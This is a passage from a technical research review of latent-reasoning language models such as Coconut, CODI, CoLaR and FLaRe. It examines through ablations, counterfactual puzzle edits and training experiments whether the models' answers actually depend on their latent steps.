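Kshirsagar compares these results with those of Switch, a latent reasoning model for mathematics. In Switch, substituting random vectors of matching length lowered the score by 9.5 points, skipping the latent step lowered it by 19.0, and substituting zeros lowered it by 66.7. The order is similar to that in chess, but random vectors did harm in mathematics. This would fit a greater reliance on latent steps in mathematical problems. However, the Switch test only covered problems the model had solved using its latent steps, so any changed answer could only lower its score.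 The set may also have been small, since the three losses match 2, 4 and 14 problems out of 21.

### Training a separate model for each task

Most of these comparisons can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of training, because researchers usually train one model on arithmetic and another on graphs.

The differences can be large. Jin and colleagues' ProsQA model trained on 17,886 puzzles for 50 passes, with one latent step for each written step. Their open GSM8K model trained on 385,620 problems for 22 passes, with two latent steps for each written step. Both updated their weights after every 128 examples:

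$$\text{ProsQA: } \frac{17{,}886 \times 50}{128} \approx 7{,}000 \text{ updates}, \qquad \text{GSM8K: } \frac{385{,}620 \times 22}{128} \approx 66{,}000 \text{ updates}$$

The arithmetic model therefore had more than nine times as many updates to learn to use its latent steps. The ProsQA model was trained on each of its puzzles more than twice as often as the arithmetic model was on each of its problems, which may have made it more likely to pick up regularities in the puzzles.

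The comparison of two-option and open GSM8K problems is much better controlled, because both use the same problems and training settings. But the two models started from different written-reasoning models, and the wrong options gave the two-option model extra information. Jin and colleagues trained only one model of each kind and call the comparison descriptive, not proof that the format caused the difference.

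In the MMLU test, training and task don't even match, since Zhang and colleagues had trained those models on PrOntoQA.

The best evidence that the task itself matters comes from the early three-mode CODI model. This one model was trained on both GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, but latent steps helped it only on GSM8K, so separate training can't explain the difference. But the gain was modest, and the datasets also differ in answer format and in how much their questions depend on prior knowledge.

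There is also good evidence that training matters when the task stays the same. On ProsQA, CoLaR needs its latent steps and Coconut doesn't.

### How to separate task from training

A better experiment would train one model on arithmetic and graph problems, each in an open and a two-option version. An open graph question could be "Which category does Tom reach after four links?", in a puzzle where only one four-link path starts at Tom. All four kinds of question would have the same number of training examples, the same range of solution lengths, and six latent steps.

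The two options should appear after the latent steps. The model would then produce the same latent vectors for both versions of a question, and an experimenter could replace them in both versions with the same vectors from another problem. Any difference in the effect of this replacement would have to come from how the model uses the vectors when it answers. The wrong options would have to be plausible enough that a model trained on the options alone scores at chance, 50%.

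To compare the formats fairly, the experimenter would look only at questions that the model normally gets right, and correct the flip rate for lucky guesses. Training four separate models, one for each kind of question and with the same number of updates, would show how much depends on training the tasks apart. Each explanation predicts a different result:

| If reliance depends mainly on | Expected result |
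|---|---|
| Answer format | Replacement disrupts more open answers than two-option answers, for both arithmetic and graphs |
| Type of problem | Replacement disrupts more arithmetic answers than graph answers, in both formats |
| What one pass can compute | Replacement disrupts more answers as solutions get longer, for all four kinds of question |
| Separate training | The four separate models differ much more from one another than the four kinds of question do in the joint model |

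Replacing the latent steps changes little whether a model uses a shortcut or solves the problem in a single pass, so the two may look the same without an additional test. The experimenter could edit one fact in a question so that the right answer changes. A model that solves the problem in a single pass should give the new answer, while a model that uses a shortcut will often keep the old one.

In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the model saw both numeric options before it took any latent steps, so it could compare them with the question from the start. Putting the options last prevents this early comparison. Including some questions with the options first would show whether the comparison makes the steps less important.

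Joint training could also hide a real difference between tasks. A model that learns to use its latent steps for arithmetic might use them for graphs too, even though it would never have learned to do so from graphs alone. The separate models would help to detect this, since the one trained only on graphs would rely less on latent steps for its graph answers than the joint model does.

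## How reliance changes during training

Removing the latent steps from a fully trained Coconut or CODI model barely changes its accuracy on ProsQA. This result alone does not show whether the model never used the steps, or used them early in training and then learned another way to reach the answer. The difference matters for training a model that relies on its steps. If the model relied on them early in training, a trainer could try to preserve that reliance, but otherwise the trainer would have to teach it.

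Aswal and colleagues tested only finished models, but they released their intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) so that others could study earlier stages. Jin and colleagues trained their own models on ProsQA and saved a checkpoint after every epoch (one pass over the training puzzles). At each checkpoint, they tested whether the model's answer still followed the facts in the question.

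### Editing one link in a puzzle

In the sample puzzle that asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus, the path to the right answer ends with "Every brimpus is a lempus". Changing this sentence to "Every brimpus is a scrompus" reverses the correct answer without changing the rest of the puzzle. A model that follows the path should now answer "scrompus".

The edit fails if Tom can still reach "lempus" by another route. Jin and colleagues therefore ran a breadth-first search on each edited graph and kept the edit only if the old answer had become unreachable and the new one reachable. They first tried editing the last link of the path, which worked for 335 puzzles, and then earlier links, which worked for 70 more. The other 95 of the 500 test puzzles have alternative routes that no single edit can block. They tested every checkpoint on the same 405 pairs of original and edited puzzles.

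*Counterfactual responsiveness* is the share of correctly answered puzzles on which the model also gives the new correct answer after the edit:

$$\text{responsiveness} = \frac{\#\{\text{right before and after the edit}\}}{\#\{\text{right before the edit}\}} = \frac{\text{joint correctness}}{\text{accuracy}}$$

Joint correctness is the share of all 405 pairs on which both answers are right. After 15 epochs, for example, the GPT-2 Coconut model answered 322 of the original puzzles correctly (79.5%) and got both answers right on 220 pairs (54.3%). Its responsiveness was 220/322, or 68.3%. On the other 102 puzzles it had first answered correctly, it kept its old answer on 41 and named neither option on 61.

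A model that ignored every edit would score 0%, and one that guessed between the two options after an edit would score about 50%. A model that gets many ordinary puzzles wrong can't be expected to score 100%. The GPT-2 model with explicit chain of thought had an accuracy of 75.6% and a responsiveness of 72.5%, so it handled the edited puzzles about as well as the originals.

### Accuracy rises while responsiveness falls

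Every five epochs, Coconut's training replaced one more written step with a latent step, up to six latent steps. The table shows the GPT-2 model at different points in this schedule.

| Epoch | Latent steps | Right on the original | Also right after the edit | Kept the old answer | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 218 | 172 | 16 | 78.9% |
| 10 | 1 | 275 | 198 | 42 | 72.0% |
| 15 | 2 | 322 | 220 | 41 | 68.3% |
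| 16 | 3 | 339 | 128 | 157 | 37.8% |
| 17 | 3 | 357 | 75 | 259 | 21.0% |
| 20 | 3 | 367 | 104 | 240 | 28.3% |
| 30 | 5 | 392 | 78 | 312 | 19.9% |
| 48 | 6 | 391 | 65 | 326 | 16.6% |

Between epochs 11 and 20, when the model took two and then three latent steps, its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6% while its responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%, a decline that could not be seen from accuracy alone.

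The ratio declined slowly before epoch 15 because the model was getting more puzzles right without following their edits. The number of pairs it got right both times was still growing, so this decline isn't really a loss. At epoch 16, however, that number fell from 220 to 128, so the model stopped following many edits that it had followed one epoch earlier.

By epoch 48, the model kept its old answer after the edit on 326 of the 391 puzzles it got right, far more than it would have kept by guessing. It seems to respond to something in the puzzle that the edit doesn't change.

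CODI's responsiveness was too low early in training to fall much. It was zero after the first epoch, stayed at or below 0.65% through epoch 18, and was 3.8% at the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, not far above the 0.3% of the GPT-2 model that answers without reasoning. With explicit chain of thought, responsiveness stayed near 70% throughout training for both short and long paths.

The difference from Coconut may arise because CODI takes all six latent steps from the first epoch instead of adding them in stages. But the two methods also differ in their losses and training settings. Jin and colleagues had to adapt CODI's code to ProsQA, and they didn't check their version against CODI's published results.

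Coconut's responsiveness also fell when Jin and colleagues trained two more GPT-2 models from different random seeds, up to epoch 25. Across the three runs, average responsiveness was 65–68% with two latent steps, 26–31% with three and 13–15% with four, while accuracy rose from about 77% to 88% and then 93%. In a Llama-3.2-1B version of Coconut, responsiveness fell by 42.3 points over the same two stages and continued to fall afterwards. The Llama version of CODI was weakly responsive throughout. Each Llama model was run only once.

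A model might also fail on edited puzzles simply because the editing makes them odd. As a control, Jin and colleagues made a second kind of edit, which changes one statement but not the answer. They managed this for 345 of the puzzles and compared accuracy on the two kinds:

| Edit | Epoch 15 | Epoch 16 | Epoch 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer stays the same | 79.4% | 86.7% | 96.8% |
| Answer changes | 62.6% | 43.2% | 20.9% |

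The model didn't break down whenever a statement changed. But a model that ignored every edit would do very well in the first row, so the control can't show that the model understood the edited puzzles. The edits that change the answer could also produce graphs that are rare in training, even though ProsQA's own generator could have made every one of them.

### Responding to the question and using the latent steps

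Responsiveness describes behaviour, and a model that solves the whole puzzle while reading it could get a perfect score without using its latent steps. To measure what happens inside the model, Jin and colleagues replaced all its current latent steps with noise of matching length and counted how many answers changed on the original puzzles. The two measures for the first GPT-2 Coconut run are:

| Epoch | Latent steps replaced | Responsiveness to edits | Answers changed by noise |
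|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 71.2% | 13.9% |
| 10 | 1 | 72.0% | 10.1% |
| 15 | 2 | 68.3% | 6.5% |
| 16 | 3 | 37.8% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 3 | 28.3% | 3.8% |
| 48 | 6 | 16.6% | 0.0% |

Jin and colleagues report that responsiveness and the effect of noise decline together. They do over the whole run, but not at the largest drop in responsiveness, between epochs 15 and 16, when responsiveness nearly halved while the effect of noise hardly changed. In the other two runs it went from 6.4% to 7.0% and from 5.9% to 4.9%.

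The noise changed at most about one answer in seven, so Coconut's early responsiveness can't have depended mainly on what the latent steps contained. It more likely came from the reasoning the model still wrote out. At epoch 15 the model took two latent steps and wrote the rest of the solution. In most edited puzzles the changed link is the last one, which the model still had to write.

The internal effect is even smaller in the Llama version of Coconut. Noise changed 4.75% of answers at the first checkpoint with a latent step and none at the last. Across ten checkpoints, this rate had a correlation of 0.888 with responsiveness, but any two quantities that both fall during training will correlate, even if they are unrelated.

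Averages like these could also hide a closer link within individual puzzles. Jin and colleagues looked for one by following three groups of puzzles in GPT-2 Coconut:

- **Stable** (41 puzzles). The model followed the edit at epochs 15 and 48.
- **Drift** (68 puzzles). It followed the edit at epoch 15 but kept the old answer at epochs 16 and 48.
- **Retention** (37 puzzles). It kept the old answer at epochs 15 and 48.

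The table gives the median reduction, across puzzles, in the model's preference for its own answer when noise was added. The preference is the log-probability of that answer minus that of the other option, so a reduction of 1.71 means that the odds in favour of the answer shrank by a factor of $e^{1.71} \approx 5.5$.

| Group | Version of the puzzle | Epoch 15 | Epoch 16 | Epoch 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
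| Stable | Edited | 1.93 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| Drift | Original | 1.87 | 2.38 | 0.20 |
| Drift | Edited | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Retention | Edited | 2.31 | 3.37 | 0.25 |

When the drift puzzles stopped following their edits, the latent steps also came to matter less for the edited versions. The size of that fall is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 1.57. On the original versions of the same puzzles, noise had a slightly larger effect than before, so the steps had not simply gone idle at epoch 16. (The noise also replaced three vectors by then instead of two.)

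The stable group shows most clearly that the model can follow edits without relying on the content of its latent steps. At epoch 48, it still followed the edits to the 41 puzzles in this group, but adding noise to its latent steps barely changed its preference.

Jin and colleagues also moved latent steps between the original and edited versions of each puzzle. Moving the first two steps changed only two of 2,430 answers, and so did moving all of them. At epoch 15, this is weak evidence about reliance, because the first two steps come before the changed link in most puzzles and so could be the same in both versions even if the model depended on them completely. At epoch 48, the whole path is latent, so the test is more informative, and its result matches the noise results.

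### Delaying the third latent step

The sharp fall at epoch 16 came just as the third latent step replaced the third written one. The timing could have been a coincidence if the model was about to learn a shortcut anyway. To test this, Jin and colleagues went back to the checkpoint from epoch 15 and trained for six more epochs with two latent steps before introducing the third.

Responsiveness stayed between 64% and 69% during the extra epochs, then fell from 65% to 44% in the first epoch with three latent steps (95% interval for the fall, 15 to 29 points). The change of stage therefore caused the loss, rather than extra training alone.

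The training code also restarts the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, at every epoch, but that can't explain the drop in responsiveness either. Responsiveness rose by an average of 0.4 points over the 43 restarts within a stage, but fell by 2.5 to 30.6 points at each of the six changes of stage.

Path length also matters. In the delayed run, puzzles with three-step solutions fell from 63% to 25%, much further than the average. These puzzles have no written reasoning left once the third latent step is added. In the original run, longer puzzles lost their responsiveness at the stage where they became fully latent, or one stage earlier.

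However, a change of stage both adds a latent step and stops training the model to write the step that the latent one replaces. The delayed run can't separate the effects of these two changes, but Hao and colleagues' variant that removes written steps without adding latent ones could. If that variant's responsiveness fell at the same stages, the loss of the written steps would be enough to explain the result.

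The later stages also seem to erase the earlier behaviour from the weights. Jin and colleagues took a Coconut model that had finished a shortened version of the schedule and limited it to two latent steps, which left it room to write the rest. Its responsiveness was 13.6%, compared with 13.3% when it took all six. Similarly, Cui and colleagues found that when they gave a finished Coconut model fewer latent steps on arithmetic, it often went straight to an answer instead of writing the remaining equations. They suggest that later stages override what the model learned in earlier ones.

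None of this means that reliance on latent steps always declines. On open-ended GSM8K problems, it rose during training.

### How training could produce a parallel search

In *Emergence of Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) show mathematically that ordinary gradient training can produce latent steps that hold several graph nodes at once, and that the network can then use these steps to answer. Earlier work had found suitable weights for a two-layer network by hand, and they wanted to know whether training would find them by itself.

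Their network reads each puzzle as a list of links between nodes. Each node has its own direction in the vector space, so a latent step can hold several nodes as a weighted sum. The second layer compares the latent step with the source of every link and adds the targets of the links that match. If $\lambda_u$ is the current weight of node $u$, with zero for nodes not yet reached, the weight of node $v$ in the next latent step is:

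$$\beta_v = \lambda_v + \mu \sum_{u \to v} \lambda_u$$

The sum covers all links into $v$, and $\mu$ is the strength of the matching. Suppose every dax is a wug and a zug, and every wug is a blicket. The latent step starts with weight 1 on "dax", and $\mu = 2$. The next step has weight 1 on "dax" and 2 each on "wug" and "zug". The step after that has weight 1 on "dax" and 4 each on "wug", "zug" and "blicket". After two steps, everything within two links of "dax" has some weight, and the model has not chosen between "wug" and "zug".

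It isn't obvious why training should lead to this, because each training example shows only one correct path. One might expect the network to learn to bet on a single branch. Zhu and colleagues explain why it doesn't by working out how $\mu$ changes during training:

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} \propto d_{\text{next}} - F(\mu)$$

Here $d_{\text{next}}$ is the number of links that run from nodes already reached to the correct next node. $F(\mu)$ is the average of this count over all nodes, weighted by the probability the network gives each node. A larger $\mu$ favours nodes with many incoming links, so $F$ grows with $\mu$.

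Suppose the correct path goes through "wug", which has one such link, but "zug" has two. If $\mu$ became very large, the network would put nearly all its probability on "zug" and be wrong. Training therefore stops raising $\mu$ at a moderate value, where both nodes keep some weight. $\mu$ levels off like this only if some competing node has more incoming links than the correct node. Otherwise it grows without limit. It also grows without limit if training rewards the network for naming *any* reachable node.

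To answer, the network gives each node a score with two parts, one for its weight in the last latent step and one for being an option in the question. Suppose the options are "blicket" and "gorple", and the last latent step gives weight to "blicket" and "wug". Then "blicket" gets both parts, "gorple" gets only the second, and "wug" gets only the first. Zhu and colleagues prove that training increases the two parts in a ratio that gives the reachable option the highest score, including on new graphs that are similar enough to the training graphs.

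They tested the theory on a two-layer network trained from random weights, which answered 96.2% of test puzzles correctly. As a stand-in for $\mu$, they measured how much more strongly the latent step attended to links leading out of the newest nodes than to other links. This difference rose for about 125 epochs and then levelled off, as predicted. In a second network, which they rewarded for every node on the search frontier instead of one, the difference was still rising after 150 epochs. But this network answered 99.0% of puzzles correctly, so a bounded $\mu$ isn't necessary for good answers.

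The search was also sensitive to the training settings. Accuracy was 67.4% with twelve layers instead of two and nothing else changed. Doubling or halving the learning rate brought accuracy to around 60%, though a longer first stage offset the effect of the lower rate.

### Why the theory and the measurements need not conflict

The proofs simplify the network a good deal. They use linear attention, treat the first layer as already trained, and assume that all nodes are interchangeable, so one number $\mu$ applies to every node. The analysis of each stage also assumes that the earlier stages succeeded.

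The theory simplifies what each position can attend to, which matters for the comparison with Jin and colleagues. In the equations, a latent step can attend to the links, but the answer can attend only to the last latent step and the two options. Information from the links can therefore reach the answer only through the latent steps. The theory explains what the latent steps will hold under this restriction, but not whether a real network with a direct path from the links to the answer would use them.

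The two models are also trained differently. Jin and colleagues' Coconut model is trained on all the remaining text at every stage, including the answer, so it can learn a shortcut from question to answer from the first epoch. Zhu and colleagues' network is trained to predict only the next node on the path, and the answer becomes a target only once all the steps before it are latent. At each stage there is also a 10% chance of training on data from an earlier stage, to keep the network from forgetting what it learned.

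The pretrained models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested hardly relied on their latent steps, while the networks they trained from random weights did. Size can't fully explain this difference, because the accuracy of a twelve-layer network as wide as GPT-2, trained from random weights, fell from 91.2% to 34.1% without its latent steps. But the networks trained from random weights were also trained to name the next node, so they differed from the pretrained models in both starting weights and training target.

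There is some evidence that the training target matters more. Cui and colleagues made a pretrained GPT-2 depend on its latent steps on ProsQA by training it only on the next step in the early stages and mixing in data from earlier stages, much as Zhu and colleagues did.

Another result from Cui and colleagues fits the theory less well. According to the theory's equations, each latent step should add nodes and drop none. Cui and colleagues let a modified Coconut model take between one and five latent steps on GSM8K problems, then randomly sampled 100 written continuations. The average number of different next steps rose from 18.8 after one latent step to 20.4 after two, then fell to 15.8 after five. They interpret the fall as pruning. But arithmetic isn't graph search, and the variety in sampled text partly reflects how unsure the model is, so the theory could still hold for the puzzles it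 was built for.

A researcher could separate the effect of pretraining from that of the training target by training a network from random weights on all the remaining text, as in ordinary Coconut, and then removing its latent steps. If the network still answered accurately, that would show that the shortcut does not require pretraining.

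## Training models to rely more on their latent steps

Ordinary Coconut training rewards a correct answer regardless of how the model reaches it, and on ProsQA the trained model barely uses what its latent steps contain. Researchers have tried to make models rely more on these steps by giving each one its own target, changing the training schedule, or replacing the latent loop with another way of generating the latent vectors.

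### Stronger targets

Cui and colleagues compared the weakly supervised methods, Coconut and CODI, with SIM-CoT and CoLaR, which tie the latent steps directly to the written solution.

SIM-CoT adds a loss to an existing method, in this case CODI. A decoder has to write out each step of the solution from the matching latent step. If $s_t$ is the written step and $h_t$ the latent one, the added loss is essentially:

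$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{explain}} = -\sum_t \log p(s_t \mid h_t)$$

For example, in the problem about the 600 employees, the decoder should be able to generate "600 × 30 / 100 = 180" from the first latent step.

CoLaR trains each latent step's vector to match the average of the model's representations of $c$ consecutive tokens in the written solution. Cui and colleagues used $c = 5$, so if "600", "×", "30", "/" and "100" are one token each, one latent step stands for all five. CoLaR also trains the model on the final answer.

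They then varied the number of latent steps at test time. CoLaR's number of steps normally varies by question, so they fixed it by inserting the marker that starts the answer. On GSM8K, accuracy generally rose with more steps for every method. With no steps, CoLaR's accuracy fell to nearly zero, while CODI on Llama still scored around 30%. On ProsQA, only CoLaR's accuracy depended on the steps, falling to about 50% without them.

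Cui and colleagues conclude that stronger supervision forces a model to put meaningful information into its latent steps and makes shortcuts less likely. SIM-CoT doesn't fit this well, because it is strongly supervised but kept its ProsQA accuracy without any latent steps. Its loss rewards a latent step for containing the written step, but doesn't require the answer to use it. There is some sign that stronger supervision has an effect on arithmetic, where noise in the latent steps reduced SIM-CoT's accuracy more than CODI's on Llama, though the two were about equal on GPT-2.

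CoLaR relied on its latent steps, but its accuracy was poor. With them, it scored 25.2% on GSM8K with Llama and 18.4% with GPT-2, while models that other researchers trained to answer without any reasoning scored 30.1% and 19.1%. CoLaR had apparently come to depend on its steps without their improving its accuracy on arithmetic, at least at this compression rate.

### Whether stronger targets leave fewer candidates

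Cui and colleagues also report a drawback. They sampled 100 final answers to each GSM8K problem and counted the distinct ones to measure how many possible solutions the latent steps keep open.

| Method | Supervision | Different answers, GPT-2 | Different answers, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Coconut | Weak | 15.8 | 10.0 |
| CODI | Weak | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| SIM-CoT | Strong | 13.6 | 7.5 |
| CoLaR | Strong | 3.2 | 7.6 |

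They infer a trade-off in which stronger supervision reduces shortcuts but narrows the range of candidates that a latent state can hold. The GPT-2 version of CoLaR fits this, but the Llama version gave more distinct answers than CODI. The cleanest comparison is between CODI and SIM-CoT, because SIM-CoT is CODI with an added target. SIM-CoT has the stronger supervision, yet it had slightly more candidates in both base models. Cui and colleagues suggest that CODI's count is low because its shortcuts are stronger.

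The count is also an indirect measure. All 100 answers came from the same latent steps, so it mainly reflects the model's uncertainty when generating the answer. The extra candidates also didn't help much. For SIM-CoT on GPT-2, at least one of the 100 answers was right on 69.6% of problems, but the most common answer was right on only 43.2%, about the same as the model's single best guess (42.2%). Losing some of these candidates might therefore reduce accuracy only slightly.

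### Returning to earlier stages

Coconut's later training stages seem to erase what the model learned in earlier ones, so one remedy is to keep training on the earlier stages. Cui and colleagues modified Coconut so that the data at stage $k$ comes from every stage $i$ up to $k$, in proportion to $i + 1$. At stage three, for example, 10% of the data comes from stage zero, 20% from stage one, 30% from stage two and 40% from stage three. This raised GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K from 34.1% to 41.1%, even when the model did all its reasoning in latent steps.

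It was not enough to make the model rely on its steps for ProsQA. For that, Cui and colleagues also had to train it, in the early stages, only on the next written step instead of on all the remaining text. They tested each change by adding very strong noise to the latent steps:

| GPT-2 Coconut on ProsQA | Accuracy | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Earlier stages mixed in | 97.4% | 94.8% |
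| Next step only | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Both changes | 93.6% | 4.4% |

Together, the two changes made the model depend on its latent steps but lowered its accuracy by 4.2 points. However, the 4.4% accuracy with noise is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model must usually have named neither option. The noise was a hundred times as long as the latent vectors, and part of the drop may have happened because noise that large made the model malfunction. Noise of the same length as the vectors would better measure how much the model relies on them.

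Mixing stages may also make a model look more reliant on its latent steps than it is. Without those steps, the GPT-2 model that Aswal and colleagues trained on mixed stages lost about four points on ProsQA but did better at arithmetic, probably because it wrote out its reasoning instead.

The same habit could explain the loss on ProsQA. GPT-2 with written reasoning scores only 79.0% there, so a model that switched to written reasoning on some puzzles would get more of them wrong. If so, the loss isn't evidence that the latent steps had become more useful. Checking what the model wrote after the removal would settle this. Neither effect appeared in the Llama version, which lost nothing on ProsQA and got slightly worse at arithmetic.

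### A target for each replaced step

SIM-CoT and CoLaR differ in more than the strength of their supervision, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. Jin and colleagues isolated the effect of a target by adding one to Coconut and changing nothing else. They had found that Coconut stops following edits to a puzzle when latent steps replace the last written steps, so they used part of the replaced text as a target for the latent step.

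Each written step in ProsQA has the form "Every terpus is a brimpus". When a latent step replaces this sentence, the model must be able to predict the first token of "brimpus" from the hidden state that becomes the latent step. If $T$ is the remaining text, $m$ the number of replaced steps, $h_j$ the hidden state for step $j$ and $c_j$ its target token, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|T| + m}\left[\sum_{t \in T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(c_j \mid h_j)\right]$$

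Ordinary Coconut uses only the first sum. The target is slightly ambiguous because, in a sample of training puzzles, 17% of these first tokens also began the name of another category in the same puzzle.

Jin and colleagues also tried *stage replay*, in which the model trains on an earlier stage with probability 0.3, so that it keeps seeing some of the steps as text. They started from the GPT-2 checkpoint after epoch five, before any step became latent, and trained for two epochs at each of the six latent stages. They then tested how responsive the model was to edited puzzles, both when it took all six latent steps and when it took two and wrote the rest of its reasoning.

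| Training change | Six latent steps: accuracy | Six latent steps: responsiveness | Two latent steps: accuracy | Two latent steps: responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 10.1% | 89.5% | 10.1% |
| Targets | 95.6% | 29.6% | 84.6% | 27.4% |
| Replay | 91.7% | 9.3% | 83.6% | 53.2% |
| Targets and replay | 95.8% | 28.2% | 88.0% | 55.5% |

With six latent steps, the targets raised responsiveness by 19.5 points (95% interval, 15.4 to 23.7) and accuracy by six points. Replay had no clear effect on responsiveness (−3.7 to 2.1 points), and using both gave about the same result as the targets alone.

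Replay helped only when the model could write out its reasoning, so the gains don't show that the model had learned to use its latent steps. With two latent steps, replay raised responsiveness by 43.1 points (38.4 to 47.8) but lowered accuracy by 5.9 points. Combining replay with the targets reduced the accuracy loss to 1.5 points.

The intervals reflect only the choice of test puzzles, not any variation from retraining the model. Jin and colleagues did repeat the experiment from the checkpoint after epoch 15, where the targets raised responsiveness by 16.0 points. Replay reduced accuracy more there, from 94.1% to 81.2% with two latent steps. All these runs used GPT-2 and ProsQA.

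Even with targets, the model failed to follow the edit on about 70% of the puzzles it had answered correctly, while GPT-2 with written reasoning failed on about 27%. The improvement also may not have come through the latent steps. Jin and colleagues tested the changed models only by editing the puzzles, not by replacing the latent steps, and the ordinary model could already follow some edits without depending on what its latent steps contained. The targets may have taught the network to work out the path while reading the question.

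### Generating a whole solution from noise

Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, replaced the latent loop altogether. Their method, FLaRe, generates a block of eight vectors together instead of feeding one vector back at a time. It has three parts:

1. An encoder compresses the equations of a written solution into eight vectors of 512 numbers each, and a decoder learns to write the solution back from them.
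2. A language model learns to generate such a block from the question, starting from random noise.
3. The same model reads the question and the block and writes the answer.

The second part uses *flow matching*, a method that learns to move gradually from noise to data. If $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\bar z$ the encoded solution, training picks a point on the straight line between them and teaches the model $v_\theta$ to predict the direction of travel:

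$$z_t = (1 - t)\,\epsilon + t\,\bar z, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} = \big\lVert v_\theta(z_t, t, x) - (\bar z - \epsilon) \big\rVert^2$$

Suppose one number in the block is −1 in the noise and 3 in the encoded solution. Halfway between them, the number is 1, and the model should predict a total change of 4. At test time, the model starts from fresh noise and usually takes 20 small moves.

The blocks a model generates are never perfect, so if it is trained to answer only from perfect blocks, it often misreads its own. Ouali and colleagues therefore trained the model on its own rough predictions half the time, which raised accuracy from 46.1% to 53.3% in one comparison.

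In a second stage, the model generates eight blocks for each of many new questions. The decoder writes out the solution in each block, and training continues on those that end in the right answer. Training also uses the error on the final answer to adjust the whole process that generated the block, not just the last part that reads it. This stage raised the Llama-3.2-1B version's accuracy on GSM8K from 55.3% to 59.1%. CODI reached 55.6%, and written reasoning reached 62.5%. But FLaRe had extra training questions and solutions, so its lead over CODI may not come entirely from the method.

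### Testing FLaRe with twin questions

Ouali and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the block by changing one number in a question to make a twin. For example, the original question might be how old Ann's brother will be in three years if Ann is 9 and he is twice her age. The answer is 21. In the twin, Ann is 8 and the answer is 19. They generated a block for the twin, inserted it into the run on the original question, and checked whether the model answered 19. They did the same with the latent steps of other models, on 824 pairs.

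| Model | Gave the twin's answer | Gave another answer | Kept the original answer | Gave the twin's answer, both questions normally right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 97.2% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| CODI | 31.8% | 48.4% | 19.8% | 68.4% |
| Coconut | 7.3% | 63.2% | 29.5% | 19.2% |
| FLaRe, first stage | 39.7% | 51.6% | 8.7% | 91.4% |
| FLaRe, second stage | 37.3% | 47.7% | 15.0% | 76.1% |

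The last column is the fairest comparison because it includes only pairs where the model could normally answer both questions. This matters because the written-reasoning model received correct reference steps for the twin, while the others received steps they had generated themselves, which were often wrong. On these pairs, FLaRe followed the inserted block more often than CODI or Coconut followed their latent steps.

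The second stage made FLaRe more accurate but less likely to follow the twin's block, and Ouali and colleagues conclude that it relies a little more on the question. Their other replacements give a more complicated picture:

| Block used for the answer | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 55.3% | 59.1% |
| Average over questions | 47.4% | 47.3% |
| None | 40.6% | 39.3% |
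| From another question | 5.9% | 21.6% |

After the second stage, a misleading block was less able to override the question, but the model depended on the block more. Losing it lowered accuracy by 14.7 points after the first stage and by 19.8 points after the second. The model still gave many right answers with the average block, which contains nothing specific to the question, so the direct path from the question can solve a large share of these problems.

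FLaRe's decoder can also be used to check whether the answer agrees with the readable solution. The decoder found the twin's values in FLaRe's block on 81% of the twin pairs where the edit changed an intermediate value. When the model gave the twin's answer, the decoded block contained those values over 90% of the time, compared with about 40% for CODI. In Coconut, the twin's values were readable on 44.7% of pairs, but the model gave the twin's answer on only 8.9%. The comparison is biased in FLaRe's favour, because its decoder was trained for this purpose, while the other models' vectors were read through their ordinary output layer.

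### Dependence and faithful reasoning

Aswal and colleagues object to treating stronger supervision as a cure for shortcuts, because forcing a model to depend on its latent steps doesn't show that the steps implement faithful reasoning. A model can need its latent steps without using them to carry out the intended solution.

A ProsQA model's latent steps could record only which of the two families of categories an entity belongs to, and the model could read its answer from them. It would have to guess without the steps, so it would pass a removal test as clearly as a model that follows the links. But it would still answer "lempus" if an experimenter changed the last link in the puzzle about Tom.

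CoLaR could be a model of this kind, since Cui and colleagues show that it needs its latent steps on ProsQA but don't show what it does with them. Running it on Jin and colleagues' edited puzzles would be a simple first check. Jin and colleagues' own models follow more edits, but an experimenter would still need to replace their latent steps with noise of matching length to find out whether the models depend on them. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that high responsiveness could come from a shortcut.

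FLaRe passes both kinds of test on many arithmetic problems, but it may not reason through the intermediate values in its block. The encoded solution includes the final answer, so when the model answers 19 after receiving the twin's block, it may have added 16 and 3 or copied the 19. The second stage doesn't rule out a faulty solution either, because it checks only the final answer.

FLaRe's encoder can turn any written solution into a block, so an experimenter could encode one that contradicts itself, such as "8 × 2 = 16, 16 + 3 = 30", and give the model that block with the original question about Ann. An answer of 30 would suggest that the model copies the last number, an answer of 19 that it calculates from the 16, and an answer of 21 that it relies on the question. The experimenter would first have to decode the block to check that it still contains the contradiction, because the encoder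 was trained on deliberately corrupted solutions and might correct the error.

A similar test would work for graph questions. In Tom's puzzle, the second latent step should hold "brimpus". If the puzzle also states that every rempus is a scrompus, the experimenter could replace that step with one holding "rempus" from a different puzzle. In that other puzzle, rempuses should not be scrompuses and "scrompus" should not be an answer option, so that the replacement step contains no hint of the new answer. A model that follows links from whatever category the step holds should then combine "rempus" with the statement in Tom's puzzle and change its answer from "lempus" to "scrompus".

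A model that merely became confused would also answer "scrompus" about half the time. The experimenter would therefore need to repeat the test with categories that lead to neither option. The result would count as evidence of reasoning only if "rempus" produced "scrompus" much more often than those categories did.

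## Testing hidden computation in models without separate latent steps

An ordinary language model has no latent loop, but it can still compute intermediate results within a single forward pass. Its "steps" are the hidden states at particular layers and positions. The model computes its answer from these states, so they trivially cause it, whereas a Coconut model's answer may bypass the latent steps. Researchers therefore need to test whether the answer depends on a particular intermediate result, and they first have to find where the model represents it.

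### A two-hop question

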